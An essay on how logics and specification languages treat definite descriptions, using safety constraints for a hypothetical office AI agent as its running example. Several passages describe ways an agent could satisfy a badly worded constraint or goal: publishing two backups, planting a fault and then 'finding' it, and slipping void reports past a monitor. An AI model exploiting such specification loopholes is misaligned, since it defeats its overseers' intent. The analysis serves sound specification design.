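The negation ¬G(ιxFx) must then have the same truth value as the negation of Russell's formula, which is his narrow-scope reading, so "The backup is not exposed" is true if there is no backup. An author who wants the wide-scope reading can write E!(ιxFx) ∧ ¬G(ιxFx), "The F exists and is not G".

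Because of the restriction to simple predicates, an engineer can change a specification's meaning by accident when replacing a negated predicate with a new basic one. Suppose the engineer introduces a basic predicate, Private, that applies to exactly those files that aren't exposed. For every existing file, Private(x) and ¬Exposed(x) have the same truth value. But if there is no backup, "Private(the backup)" is false and "¬Exposed(the backup)" is true.

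### "The" as a binary quantifier

Kürbis (2023), in *A survey of systems formalising Definite Descriptions by Binary Quantification*, keeps Russell's idea that descriptions have meaning only in whole sentences. He writes "the F is G" as a single formula, Ix[F, G], in which I is a quantifier that takes two formulas instead of one. Scope is then visible without extra markers:

- Wide: Ix[F, ¬G]
- Narrow: ¬Ix[F, G]

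In negative free logic, Ix[F, G] is equivalent to Russell's formula, so the new quantifier makes formulas easier to read but doesn't let anyone state anything new. Positive free logic needs different rules, because there "the F is G" may be true even if no F exists.

Kürbis considers two sets of rules for positive free logic. The first ensures that Ix[F, G] agrees with Russell's analysis when the F exists, and leaves almost everything else open. These rules are complicated, and they don't even let us prove that the F is the F. The second set drops the existence requirement but keeps uniqueness, so Ix[F, G] is true if exactly one thing in the whole domain, existing or not, is F, and that thing is G. These rules are much simpler, and a version of the cancellation principle follows from them without a special axiom.

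However, the simpler rules can make "The backup is encrypted" false even when the only existing backup is encrypted. Suppose monday.db is that backup, but the outer domain also contains a planned backup that nobody has made. The sentence is then false because the whole domain contains two backups. One half of Lambert's Law fails for this reason. Kürbis also points out that his rules conflict with Lambert's view that "the F is G" can be true when there are several Fs.

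### Three theories that prove too much

FD1 has to assume cancellation as an axiom, and FD2 proves it only by giving all empty terms one referent. In his 2026 paper, Kürbis looks for a theory in between that derives cancellation from something more basic. His approach comes from proof-theoretic semantics, the view that a logical word gets its meaning from the rules for using it in proofs. On this view, the rules for reaching a conclusion with the word should balance the rules for drawing further conclusions from it. The usual rules for "the" in MFD don't balance, so he tries three repairs:

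- **FDA** removes the restriction to existing things from one half of Lambert's Law, so that t is the F if the existing Fs are exactly the existing things identical to t. This turns out to be equivalent to FD2.
- **FDH** removes the restriction from both halves. Let F be "identical to itself". The thing identical to itself is trivially the thing identical to itself, so by the new axiom every existing thing is identical to it. At most one thing can then exist.
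- **FDI** changes the rules in another way, which makes every description denote every non-existent thing. "The thing identical to s" then denotes the same thing as an empty term. By cancellation, it also denotes s, so s doesn't exist. Since s can be any term, nothing exists.

The result for FDH is awkward for proof-theoretic semantics because FDH's rules are as well balanced as any. Kürbis lists possible causes, including positive free logic and the decision to treat descriptions as terms, but thinks it would be rash to choose one without further philosophical work. His results rule out one route to an intermediate theory and leave others open. They also correct some of his earlier claims about FDA and FDH. For specification writers, a new rule for "the" needs more than a consistency check, since FDH is consistent and still useless.

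### Proof systems for truth-value gaps

Neutral free logic is the closest formal counterpart to Strawson's view, but it has had few proof systems. Indrzejczak and Petrukhin provide one for each of Kleene's two logics. Their main theorem is that "cut" is admissible, meaning that any proof that goes through an intermediate result can be replaced by one that doesn't. This makes proof search more manageable, because a program doesn't have to guess useful intermediate results. The theorem covers only descriptions without other descriptions inside them, so it excludes "the key of the backup" if both descriptions are written with iota.

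They also claim that Lambert's Law is true in all their structures, which limits where gaps can occur. If there is no backup, "notes.txt is the only existing backup" is false. With Kleene's "if", Lambert's Law can then be true only if "The backup is notes.txt" is also false, not merely without a value. Their general definition for simple sentences appears to leave that identity without a value, so identities seem to need their own definition.

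*Normalisation for a Neutral Free Logic with Definite Descriptions* (Petrukhin 2026) handles such cases with separate rules for "the F is not t" and "the F does not exist". For example, if notes.txt exists and isn't a backup, one can prove that the backup is not notes.txt, even if there is no backup. The main theorem is that every proof in a restricted but equivalent version of the system has a normal form without detours. Unlike the 2024 systems, this one doesn't assume that "the F exists" is always true or false. Petrukhin expects a three-valued semantics to fit but doesn't provide one.

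### The theories side by side

Each cell gives the value of "the F is G" first and that of "the F is not G" second. "Opposite" means that one sentence is true and the other false. G is a simple predicate other than identity.

| Theory | Exactly one F exists | No F exists | Several Fs exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, narrow-scope description | opposite | false / true | false / true |
| Russell, wide-scope description | opposite | false / false | false / false |
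| Strawson | opposite | no value / no value | no value / no value, unless the context singles one out |
| Negative free logic | opposite | false / true | false / true |
| Positive free logic, MFD or FD1 | opposite | opposite, but the axioms don't settle which is true | as with no F |
| Positive free logic, FD2 | opposite | opposite, and the same for every empty description | as with no F |
| Neutral free logic | opposite | no value / no value | no value / no value |
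| Kürbis's simpler quantifier, Ix[F, G] / Ix[F, ¬G] | opposite, but false / false if there is also a non-existent F | opposite if there is exactly one non-existent F, otherwise false / false | false / false |

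## What do specification languages do when the described thing does not exist?

Suppose that the office agent's specification contains the sentence "The backup is encrypted", but the agent hasn't made a backup yet. Specification languages treat such a sentence in at least six ways. In some languages the tool rejects it, in some it is false, and in some it can be neither proved nor refuted.

### Default values

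The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has an operator for definite descriptions, THE:

```
encrypted (THE x. backup x)
```

If exactly one x is a backup, the part in parentheses denotes that x. No rule determines which file it denotes otherwise, but it still denotes some file, because every expression in this logic has a value. This is a default-value reading, in which "the F" denotes an arbitrary or fixed object if there is no unique F. Isabelle/HOL's logic descends from a type theory that Alonzo Church published in 1940. Farmer (2008), in *Andrews' Type Theory with Undefinedness*, describes the value of a description with no unique referent in a standard version of that theory as "unspecified".

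If the only relevant premise is that no backup exists, Isabelle can prove neither the sentence nor its negation, because the arbitrary file may or may not be encrypted. It can prove that the backup is not a backup, because nothing is a backup. If there is no key file either, it can also prove that the backup is the key file, as in Lambert's FD2, because the two predicates are then the same function and THE must give the same result for both.

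The arbitrary value can also become known by accident. If notes.txt is the only file in the domain, "the backup" must denote notes.txt, so if notes.txt is encrypted, Isabelle can prove that the backup is encrypted.

Lamport's TLA+ has a similar operator that doesn't require uniqueness:

```
Encrypted(CHOOSE x \in Files : Backup(x))
```

If there are backups, CHOOSE denotes one of them. The language does not specify which, but it is always the same one for the same set. If there are no backups, the value is unspecified, as in Isabelle. TLC, the usual checker for TLA+, cannot compute an unspecified value, so it stops with an error in this case.

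In Lean, the default for division is fixed: x / 0 = 0. *Partial functions and undefined terms* explains that a designer can pick whichever value is most convenient. If 0⁻¹ is 0, for example, the equation (x⁻¹)⁻¹ = x is true for every number, and a program can simplify with it without first checking that x isn't zero. But suppose that a specification limits the average cost of a backup:

```
cost / backups ≤ 5
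```

If the agent has spent 400 EUR and made no backups, the average in Lean is 400 / 0 = 0, so Lean can prove that the agent met the limit.

Metamath, a proof system usually used with set theory, makes every improper description denote the empty set. If there is no backup, the truth of "The backup is encrypted" then depends on how the specification defines encryption. Suppose a file is a set of records, and a file is encrypted if every record in it is unreadable without the key. The sentence is then true, because the empty set has no records that could be readable.

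Default values make almost no extra work for the author or the prover, but the reader has to notice that a theorem about "the backup" may concern some other file. Default values also help automatic tools a lot, because the tools can use ordinary logic and assume that every term denotes. This assumption permits congruence closure, a fast method for working out which expressions must be equal. *Subtypes for Specifications* (Rushby, Owre and Shankar, 1998) describes this method as essential for effective automation.

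### A condition to prove first

Rushby and Owre describe PVS, a proof assistant that keeps ordinary logic but restricts what an author may write. In PVS, a predicate can define a type. Division, for instance, requires a second argument from the type of nonzero numbers. When PVS cannot tell from ordinary type checking that an argument belongs to the required type, it generates a condition for someone to prove. An author can declare a "the" in the same style:

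```
the(p: (unique?)): (p)
```

Here the predicate unique? is true of a property if exactly one thing has it. The declaration means the function accepts only such properties and its result has the property. If a specification contains encrypted?(the(backup?)), PVS generates the condition unique?(backup?). The condition is false on a server without backups, so nobody can prove it. PVS lets users postpone such proofs, but it marks every affected theorem as incomplete.

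This is an existence-requiring reading, on which "the F" may be used only where exactly one F exists. Whoever does the proofs must show that this condition holds. No algorithm can settle all such conditions, although Rushby and Owre report that PVS settles many of them automatically. The types also help the prover later, because they establish that the result is a backup and no axiom is needed to show it.

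PVS takes context into account only from left to right. It accepts "If there is exactly one backup, the backup is encrypted", because the first half guarantees the condition the second half needs. It would not accept "The backup is encrypted, or there is not exactly one backup", although the two sentences are logically equivalent. Rushby and Owre considered a symmetric rule but rejected it for simplicity and speed.

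The conditions can also expose errors unrelated to the word "the". One of the paper's examples is a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers. The obvious axiom says that min(s) is a member of s and no larger than any other member. If s is empty, the axiom implies that the empty set has a member, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. Moving the membership requirement into the function's type reveals the mistake, because PVS then generates a false condition. A function for the largest member also fails on infinite sets of natural numbers, which have no largest member. An engineer who writes "the newest backup in s is a member of s" risks the same contradiction if s can be empty.

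### A proof inside the term

In a dependent type theory, the proof can be an ingredient of the term itself. In Lean:

```
def OneBackup := { x : File // Backup x ∧ ∀ y, Backup y → y = x }

def theBackup (h : OneBackup) : File := h.val
```

Here h pairs a file with a proof that it is the only backup, and "the backup" is that file, which Lean writes h.val. "Encrypted theBackup" is a type error because theBackup is a function that has not been given its argument h. On a server without backups there is no h to give it, so the author cannot state unconditionally that the backup is encrypted.

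The author can still put a quantifier in front, and has to choose which one:

- ∀ h : OneBackup, Encrypted (theBackup h)
- ∃ h : OneBackup, Encrypted (theBackup h)

If no backup exists, the ∀ version is vacuously true and the ∃ version is false. The ∃ version is equivalent to Russell's formula.

This reading is also existence-requiring, but here the author has to supply the proof or a variable that stands for it. The checker only has to confirm that h has the right type. In Lean, a program cannot extract the file from a proof of the plain statement "exactly one backup exists". Lean's axiom of choice provides a term for the file, but not a procedure that finds it. The pair type avoids this problem because it stores the file as data.

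### Undefined terms, but only two truth values

Farmer starts from what he calls the traditional approach in mathematics, where a term may be undefined but every formula is true or false. His logic has an axiom for improper descriptions and another for predicates with undefined arguments. With ∃! for "there is exactly one" and t↑ for "t is undefined", they give:

- ¬∃!x Backup(x) → (ιx Backup(x))↑
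- t↑ → ¬Encrypted(t)

If there is no backup, the first formula makes "the backup" undefined, and the second therefore makes "The backup is encrypted" false. A prover can refute the sentence in two steps. The truth values match those of Russell's analysis with the narrowest possible scope, although the description remains a genuine term.

As in negative free logic, "The backup is the backup" is also false when there is no backup. Farmer therefore adds a relation weaker than equality, written ≃, which is true if both sides are undefined or both are defined and equal.

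Users of this logic can write short formulas without stating each time that a term is defined. However, the prover has more work, because it must still distinguish wide scope from narrow scope. If there is no backup, (λx.¬Encrypted(x))(ιx Backup(x)) is false and ¬Encrypted(ιx Backup(x)) is true. The prover may replace one formula with the other only after proving that the backup exists, whereas ordinary type theory always allows the replacement.

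Farmer's proof system is also larger than that of the logic he modified, with thirteen axiom schemas (patterns for axioms) and two rules of inference instead of five and one. He proves that it is sound and complete. The proof assistant IMPS uses a related logic. Rushby and Owre note that IMPS may have to prove similar definedness conditions many times within one proof, though it reduces this repetition by storing earlier results.

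### A third truth value

VDM, a specification method for software, is associated with a logic that allows gaps in truth value. Barringer, Cheng and Jones (1984), in *A Logic Covering Undefinedness in Program Proofs*, developed it because recursive definitions often produce partial functions and a loop may never finish for some inputs. VDM's description operator is called iota:

```
encrypted(iota f in set files & backup(f))
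```

If exactly one file is a backup, the iota expression denotes that file. Otherwise the expression is undefined and the whole sentence has no truth value, so neither the sentence nor its negation is provable. Under this reading, anyone who wants to prove either one must show that exactly one file is a backup.

VDM's outcome resembles Isabelle's but has a different cause. In Isabelle, the sentence is true or false in every structure, but the axioms don't determine which. In VDM, the sentence may have no truth value at all, so VDM's logic can't prove "The backup is encrypted or the backup is not encrypted", which Isabelle can. A proof by cases in VDM must first show that the sentence has a truth value. Tools built for ordinary logic don't work directly, though they can help once someone has proved that the terms involved are defined.

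In return, the order of a formula's parts doesn't matter. VDM's "or" is true if either half is true, even if the other half has no value, so the sentence that PVS accepts in only one order is true in both. Rushby and Owre give a harder example, the function subp(i, j), which computes i − j by counting up from j to i and is undefined if j is larger than i. For any natural numbers i and j, subp(i, j) = i − j or subp(j, i) = j − i, because at least one of the two calls succeeds. PVS rejects this formula because it requires a proof that the first call always succeeds.

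### Translating the description away

IDP is a system that searches for structures in which a set of formulas is true. In De Cat, Bogaerts and colleagues (2014), in *Predicate Logic as a Modelling Language*, the example of an uncertain term is "Unicorn". White(Unicorn) could mean that if the unicorn exists, it is white, or that the unicorn exists and is white. After what they describe as some years of experimenting, the designers chose the second meaning. For a constant theBackup that may lack a value, the translation is:

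Encrypted(theBackup) ⟺ ∃x (theBackup = x ∧ Encrypted(x))

In IDP, Encrypted(theBackup) is false if there is no backup. IDP translates only the smallest formula that contains the term, which leaves the negation outside, so ¬Encrypted(theBackup) is true. This reading depends on scope, as Russell's does, but needs no uniqueness clause because a constant has at most one value. An author who means that a backup exists and is unencrypted has to write that out, and the reader has to remember that ¬Encrypted(theBackup) does not imply that a backup exists.

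The Rodin tools for the specification language Event-B require proofs of existence, and De Cat and colleagues explain why they didn't require them. In a planning problem, Do(t) stands for the action at time t, and some times may have no action. An author would have to state in advance which times have one, which can be very hard. With a constant such as Unicorn, this is impossible if nobody knows beforehand whether the thing exists. A planner for the office agent has the same problem, because part of its task is to work out whether there will be a backup.

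The rule also affects expressions that don't look like descriptions. In IDP, the maximum of an empty set is undefined, but its sum is 0. So if there are no backups, "The largest backup is under 5 GB" is false, but "The backups together are under 5 GB" is true.

These are the verdicts for a server with no backup:

| Language | "The backup is encrypted" | "The backup is not encrypted" | Reading | Main burden on |
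|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle/HOL, TLA+ | neither provable nor refutable | neither provable nor refutable | default-value | reader |
| PVS | rejected, because its condition is unprovable | rejected | existence-requiring | prover |
| Lean, with the pair type | rejected as a type error | rejected | existence-requiring | author |
| Farmer's logic | false | true | scope-based in effect | prover and reader |
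| VDM | no truth value, so neither provable nor refutable | no truth value | existence-requiring | prover |
| IDP | false | true | scope-based | author and reader |

### The dispute over underspecification

Gries and Schneider (1995), in *Avoiding the undefined by underspecification*, prefer to give every term a value and leave open what the value is, because this is simpler. For example, "if y ≠ 0, then y / y = 1" is true when y is 0, whatever 0 / 0 is. Nobody has to prove that the division is defined, and the logic needs neither a third truth value nor a rule about the order of the two halves.

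An arbitrary value also cannot lead to a wrong theorem if the axioms are consistent, because whatever follows from them is true for every possible choice of the value. When the value is fixed, a proof can rely on that particular choice and reach a wrong theorem, as with the average cost of zero backups.

Recursive definitions need more care because they can lead to contradictions. A programmer can write a function with f(n) = f(n) + 1, and the computation will never end. But if f(n) has to be a number, subtracting it from both sides gives 0 = 1. *Partial Functions in a Total Setting* (Finn, Fourman and Longley, 1996) solves this problem within ordinary logic. It gives axioms that describe a total extension of the partial function, and proves that the system is consistent.

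Critics object that default values conceal mistakes. Rushby and Owre call artificial values for terms such as x / 0 "clumsy" and warn that they can introduce inconsistencies. An author who writes "the backup" usually assumes that there is one, and with a default value no error message appears if the assumption is wrong. A failed proof may reveal the mistake if the sentence is something to prove, but there may be no sign of it if the sentence is a premise. From the premise that the backup has the same contents as the database, Isabelle can derive that some file has those contents, even if there is no backup. A consistency check wouldn't find the mistake, because "the backup" would then refer to an arbitrary file, which could have those contents. In Farmer's logic or in IDP, the premise contradicts the absence of a backup, so the same check would find the mistake.

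There is some evidence that such mistakes are common. Z/EVES, a tool that checks that every expression in a specification written in the language Z is defined, reportedly found errors in every specification it was used to check. Rushby and Owre repeat this second-hand and don't say how many specifications there were or how serious the errors were.

The evidence supports checking that a described thing exists, but it doesn't count against ordinary two-valued logic. PVS uses that logic with total functions, and its type checker generates the existence conditions separately. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the conditions are worth the work. Rushby and Owre say they have found it "not onerous", though they are describing their own system, and Lamport and Paulson think types are more trouble than they are worth in many specifications. The conditions are probably most valuable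 when an AI system writes the proofs, because a person who only receives a finished proof misses the chance to discover, while working on it, that there is no backup.

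## Which reading of "the" suits a goal, and which a report?

"The backup is not exposed" can be a constraint on the office agent or the content of its report. Someone who sets the constraint wants no backup to be exposed, however many there are, while someone who reads the report probably also wants to know that a backup exists.

### One constraint, four formulas

Here are four ways to write the constraint for a single state, with "the" as a quantifier where it occurs in square brackets:

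- Negation inside: [the x: Backup(x)] ¬Exposed(x). There is exactly one backup, and it is not exposed.
- Negation outside: ¬[the x: Backup(x)] Exposed(x). It is not the case that there is exactly one backup and it is exposed.
- Existence-requiring: ¬Exposed(the backup). This has a truth value only where exactly one backup exists.
- No backup exposed: ∀x (Backup(x) → ¬Exposed(x)).

| State of the server | Negation inside | Negation outside | Existence-requiring | No backup exposed |
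|---|---|---|---|---|
| One backup, safe | true | true | true | true |
| One backup, exposed | false | false | false | false |
| No backup | false | true | no value | true |
| Two backups, both exposed | false | true | no value | false |

If the negation is outside the description, the constraint is met even when two backups are exposed, because there is no unique backup. An agent could copy the backup and publish both files, one after the other, without ever violating the constraint.

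The constraint is too strict with the negation inside. It is false before the agent has made a backup, so a run that starts on an empty server violates "always" in its first state. It is also false if there are two safe backups, and many companies keep a spare on purpose.

The existence-requiring form has no verdict in the last two states, so a monitor needs a rule for them. Treating a missing value as a violation gives the same verdicts as the formula with negation inside, while letting the run continue gives the same verdicts as the formula with negation outside. PVS would accept "If there is exactly one backup, the backup is not exposed", but this sentence is true in the same states as the formula with negation outside. An engineer who adds the condition to satisfy the type checker therefore also lets the agent publish two backups.

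"No backup is exposed" gives the verdict most people would want in all four states. On an empty server it is vacuously true, which is harmless in a constraint as long as a separate goal requires a backup. But the constraint can be too broad. If a colleague published an old backup last year, it is false from the start, whatever the agent does.

### When the backup changes

A non-rigid term can pick out different things at different times or in different possible situations. *Non-Rigid Designators in Modal and Temporal Free Description Logics* (Artale, Kontchakov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "the General Chair of KR", where KR is a conference on knowledge representation. In 2024 the General Chair was Pierre, and in other years it is someone else. Suppose that in 2024 Pierre works in Europe and always will. It follows that the General Chair works in Europe in 2024, but not that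 whoever is General Chair in later years will.

"The backup" is non-rigid too. Suppose that the company calls only its current copy the backup, and that the agent replaces it during the run:

| State | What the agent does | The backup | Exposed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts | monday.db | none |
| 1 | makes tuesday.db the backup and retires monday.db | tuesday.db | none |
| 2 | moves monday.db to a public archive | tuesday.db | monday.db |

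The customers' data is now public. Whether the agent has violated the constraint depends on the order of "always" and "the":

- De dicto: G [the x: Backup(x)] ¬Exposed(x). At every moment, whatever is then the backup is unexposed.
- De re: [the x: Backup(x)] G ¬Exposed(x). The thing that is now the backup is unexposed at every moment.

De dicto means "about what is said", and de re means "about the thing". The de dicto formula is true on this trace because it concerns monday.db only in state 0 and tuesday.db after that. The de re formula is false because it selects monday.db in state 0 and refers to it in every later state. If the agent had published tuesday.db instead and kept monday.db private, the de dicto formula would be false and the de re formula true, so neither formula implies the other.

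The earlier formula G ¬Exposed(b), in which b names a place on the server, has the same gap as the de dicto version. It covers whatever is at /backups/customers.db, but not an old copy that the agent has moved elsewhere.

A stronger formula covers both cases:

G ∀x (Backup(x) → G ¬Exposed(x))

From the moment a file becomes a backup, nobody without authorisation can ever read it. This condition is false on both versions of the trace and works for any number of backups. It also forbids publishing monday.db after someone has overwritten it with harmless test data, because it tracks the file and not the contents.

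The de re formula also causes trouble on an empty server. Artale and colleagues count a de re statement as false if its description denotes nothing in the current state, so the agent would violate the constraint before making any backup. Their logic lets an author make a name rigid by adding an axiom that the name will always denote what it denotes now. An engineer could do something similar by recording a permanent identifier for each backup when the agent creates it, and writing the constraint about that identifier.

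### Looking for something that may not exist

Now suppose that the backup program keeps crashing and the agent's goal is to find the fault that causes the crash. There may be one fault, several that only cause a crash together, or none, if the cause is a failing disk. With Found(x) for "the agent has identified x", the two orders are:

- De re: [the x: CausesCrash(x)] F Found(x)
- De dicto: F [the x: CausesCrash(x)] Found(x)

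If no single fault exists at the start, the de re goal is false and the agent cannot make it true. The agent could still achieve the de dicto goal by introducing a fault of its own and then identifying it. An author can prevent this by requiring that the fault was present at the start, and can also let the agent succeed another way, such as by reporting evidence that no single fault is responsible.

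A person can search for something that doesn't exist, but can't find it. In 1951, Alonzo Church used this difference to argue against Russell's analysis of descriptions. His example was "Ponce de León searched for the Fountain of Youth", which Russell's analysis turns into the claim that there is exactly one Fountain of Youth and Ponce de León searched for it. The original sentence is true even though the fountain doesn't exist, so the analysis must be wrong. Russell could give a description narrower scope in sentences with "believed that" or "not", but "searched for" is followed only by a noun phrase, so there is no inner sentence for the description to take as its scope.

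*How to Russell a Frege-Church* (Kaplan, 1975) shows that a similar problem arises even when the object exists. Schliemann sought the site of Troy. If that site is also the site of Burbank, Russell's analysis implies that he sought the site of Burbank.

W. V. Quine supplied the missing sentence by paraphrasing "look for" as "endeavour to find". On this paraphrase, Ponce de León endeavoured to make it true that he found the Fountain of Youth, which places the description inside a clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* reports Barbara Partee's objection that search verbs are not all synonyms, since groping for something is not rummaging about for it. Later writers therefore keep the original verb, as in "looking to find". The evidence for a hidden clause in English is mixed. "Physics will need some new computers next year" can mean that the need arises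 next year or that the computers should arrive then, which suggests a hidden "get", but "Physics will shop for some new computers next year" has only one meaning.

This matters less in a specification, because the writer can spell out the clause whether or not English contains one. A search goal then becomes a condition on what the agent is trying to make true.

### The backup as an office

Church preferred Gottlob Frege's approach, on which a phrase has a sense as well as a referent, and a search relates a person to the sense. Later logicians, beginning with Rudolf Carnap, replaced senses with individual concepts. An individual concept is a function that gives, for each possible situation, the thing that fits the description there. Raclavský follows the logician Pavel Tichý in calling such functions "offices" and their values "occupants". An office can be vacant, in which case the function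 has no value. In Tichý's version the value also depends on the time, and on an initially empty server the office of the backup might look like this:

| Time | Occupant |
|---|---|
| 0 | vacant |
| 1 | monday.db |
| 2 | tuesday.db |

The office is like a saved search, and the occupant is like its result at one moment. The de re constraint keeps the result from running the search once, while the de dicto constraint uses a new result in every state. Someone looking for the backup is related to the search itself, which exists even when it returns nothing.

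In Raclavský's type theory, an office D has the type ω → ι, a function from possible worlds to individuals, and D_w is its occupant in world w. (He leaves out times to keep the formulas short.) "Ponce de León searched for the Fountain of Youth" becomes:

S_w(L, FY)

Here S is searching, L is Ponce de León and FY is the office. The rule for introducing "there is" can replace FY but not FY_w, because FY_w doesn't occur in the formula. So we can infer that there is an office of the Fountain of Youth, but not that there is a fountain. Substitution fails for a similar reason. If a spring called Endora happens to be the Fountain of Youth, the two offices have the same occupant in this world, but inferring that Ponce de León searched for Endora requires the stronger premise that the offices are identical.

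The same restriction helps the office agent. If the agent is looking for the newest backup, and the newest backup is currently monday.db, it doesn't follow that the agent is looking for monday.db. If tuesday.db appears during the search, the agent should return tuesday.db.

Raclavský calls Church's argument "decisive", which seems too strong given Quine's paraphrase. Kaplan also weakened the argument. He had expected verbs such as "seek" to require Frege's additional entities, but he found rules for translating every sentence of a language modelled on Church's into one that has the same truth value in every possible world and refers only to the kinds of things Russell accepted, with minor adjustments. The translation assumes that one can meaningfully ask whether an individual in one possible world is the same as one in another, which some philosophers deny. It also departs from Russell by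 giving improper descriptions a chosen object to denote.

The office account, like other theories based on possible worlds, can't distinguish two descriptions that agree in every possible situation, because both give the same function. The largest prime number and the largest even number exist in no situation, so a search for one would be the same as a search for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a glass of water but not a glass of H₂O. Raclavský's type theory also has types for computations, which can differ even if their results agree, as 3 × 1 and 5 − 2 do, but his treatment of searching doesn't use them.

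The philosophical choice makes little difference to checking a run. A search for D succeeds when the agent finds whatever occupies D at that time, as the de dicto goal requires.

### False or void

Suppose the agent reports "The backup is encrypted" when there is no backup. The report is false for Russell and void (neither true nor false) for Strawson.

With T for true, F for false and ⊥ for no value, Raclavský's rules for Strawson's view permit these inferences about the office D of the backup:

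| Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Encrypted(D_w) : T or F | ∃x (D_w = x) : T |
| ¬∃x (D_w = x) : T | Encrypted(D_w) : ⊥ |
| Encrypted(D_w) : ⊥, and Encrypted(y) has a value for any y | ∃x (D_w = x) : F |

The proof in the middle row is by contradiction. If the office had an occupant x, then D_w = x would be true, and so would the existence claim, contradicting the premise. The office is therefore vacant, and a predicate applied to a vacant office has no value. The bottom row needs its extra premise because the predicate may have no value for some objects. If Encrypted had no value for corrupted files, a void report might mean that the backup exists and is corrupted.

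"Void" is more useful to a reader than "false". After a false report, a technician might try to encrypt the backup, whereas after a void report, the technician would know to look for it first. But Russell's analysis can provide the same information if the agent reports existence, uniqueness and encryption separately, because the reader can then see which claim failed.

The rules for the agent must also account for void reports. A monitor has to block every report that isn't true, because one that blocks only false reports would let void ones through. In Raclavský's system, the agent can't avoid the problem by adding "if there is exactly one backup" to its report, because a conditional is void when either part is.

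Negative reports need more attention than positive ones, because "The backup is not exposed" can be true when the server has no backup. A manager who reads it would probably conclude that the company has a safe backup. The report supports that conclusion only if the negation is inside the scope of "the", as in the formula that made the constraint too strict. The agent and its readers also have to agree on the scope in advance, because Said(a, "The backup is not exposed", t) records only the words.

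### What the agent believes about the backup

A description can also fall inside or outside "the agent believes that":

- De dicto: B_a [the x: Backup(x)] Encrypted(x)
- De re: [the x: Backup(x)] B_a Encrypted(x)

Suppose tuesday.db is the backup, but the agent thinks monday.db is the backup and believes monday.db is encrypted. It has no opinion about tuesday.db. Then the de dicto statement is true and the de re statement is false. If the agent instead believes tuesday.db is encrypted but thinks it is an old log file, the de re statement is true, though the agent may still have no belief about "the backup".

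The sincerity of a report depends on the de dicto belief, because that has the same content as the message. De dicto belief can exist without a backup. Artale, Hampson and colleagues (2025), in *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions*, give a related example about Vulcan, a planet once thought to orbit between the Sun and Mercury:

◇ (vulcan = ιz OrbitsBetween(z, sun, mercury))

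The diamond means "it is conceivable that". The formula can be true even if neither the name nor the description denotes anything in the actual world, because both are evaluated in the conceivable situation. Without the diamond, the identity would be false in that case.

Safety often depends on the de re belief. The agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup may have had a good de dicto goal, to delete the temporary backup. Its mistake was a de re belief: it believed of the home directory that it was the temporary backup. A monitor that compares the agent's stated plan with its instructions would find that they match. To catch the error, it would have to work out which directory the command affects and check whether that directory is the temporary backup.

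### Goals with "I" and "we" in them

People also describe things by how the things relate to them, as in "my files" or "our customers". Philosophers call such a reference de se, "about oneself". The shared part of the goal is a property such as λx.Protects(x, the files of x). An employee with this property protects the employee's files, but an agent that adopted it unchanged would protect its own files instead.

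This could matter for AI systems that learn their goals by observing people. Such a system would observe that people care a great deal about human beings. They may care about human beings as such (de re), whatever has some valued feature such as intelligence (de dicto), or their own kind (de se). The de se description is arguably the best explanation, because evolution would favour caring about one's own kind and because it would otherwise be a coincidence that people everywhere chose their own species. But a machine that copied the de se goal would care about machines, and one that copied the de dicto goal would care about anything with more of the valued feature.

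The problem doesn't arise for every learning method. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what a person wants from the person's behaviour, and treats the person as an object in its world model. If someone reaches for a biscuit, the program would infer the goal that this person gets a biscuit, not the goal "I get a biscuit". One can object that this goal doesn't contain enough information to act on, since it leaves out why the person wants the biscuit, which the program needs in order to handle a conflict with the person's health.

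But a system that explains people's concern for humanity as de se could still have a goal that uses a rigid term for human beings. In a written specification, the author can explicitly replace the de se term with a rigid one. In a trained system nobody writes the goal down, so developers would have to test whether training produced the de se goal or the rigid one.

### What each choice costs

The table uses "never expose the backup" as the constraint, goals about the fault, and reports about the backup:

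| Choice | Constraint | Goal | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that exactly one exists | An empty server or a safe spare copy violates it. | "Find the fault" is out of reach if there is no single fault. | A false report may mean no backup, several, or an unencrypted one. |
| Put the description inside "not" | Two exposed backups satisfy it. | "Do not leave the fault unrepaired" is met with two unrepaired faults. | "The backup is not exposed" is true when there is none. |
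| Require existence first | The monitor needs a rule for every other state. | Nobody can state the goal before proving that there is one fault. | A ban on false reports misses void ones. |
| Replace "the" with "every" or "no" | Leaks from before the run count against the agent. | "Repair every fault" is met if there are none. | The reader cannot infer that a backup exists. |
| De re | Later backups are unprotected. | Finding a fault that appears later does not count. | The reader must know which file is the backup. |
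| De dicto | Retired copies are unprotected. | The agent can create something that fits the description. | A reader who checks later may look at a different file. |

A specification can combine several of these. With Made(x) for "the agent made x during this run", the office agent's assignment could be:

- Goal: F ∃x (Backup(x) ∧ Made(x))
- Constraint: G ∀x (Backup(x) → G ¬Exposed(x))
- Content of the report: [the x: Backup(x) ∧ Made(x)] Encrypted(x)

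Made(x) stops the agent from meeting the goal with an existing backup, and it keeps old backups from making the report false. But if the agent makes a second backup to be safe, the report is false even when both files are encrypted.

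## How much can a safety specification say and still be checked?

The office agent's main constraint is now G ∀x (Backup(x) → G ¬Exposed(x)), which means that once a file is a backup, nobody without authorisation can ever read it. A program can evaluate this formula on the log of a finished run by going through the states and the files. It is much harder to show in advance that an agent will always satisfy it, and in some languages no program can answer such questions in every case. The difficulty depends on the language and on the question:

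- Satisfiability: could anything make the formula true? If not, the specification contradicts itself.
- Checking a finite system, or "model checking": does every run of a given system with finitely many states satisfy the formula?
- Synthesis: is there an agent that satisfies the formula whatever its surroundings do, and if so, what does it look like?
- Proof search: does the formula follow from the premises?
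- Proof checking: is this finished proof correct?

Complexity theorists classify decidable questions by how much time or memory the hardest cases need as the input gets longer. For a question in the class NP, every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. PSPACE allows memory that grows polynomially with the input's length n. EXPTIME allows time of roughly 2ⁿ, and 2EXPTIME allows 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For n = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2 to the power of 2ⁿ has 309 digits. NEXPTIME is like NP, but the evidence may be exponentially long. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any question in it. Many real specifications are much easier than the worst case.

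| Language | A condition that the language above it cannot state | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | (start: "If this file is uploaded, it is encrypted") | satisfiability | NP-complete |
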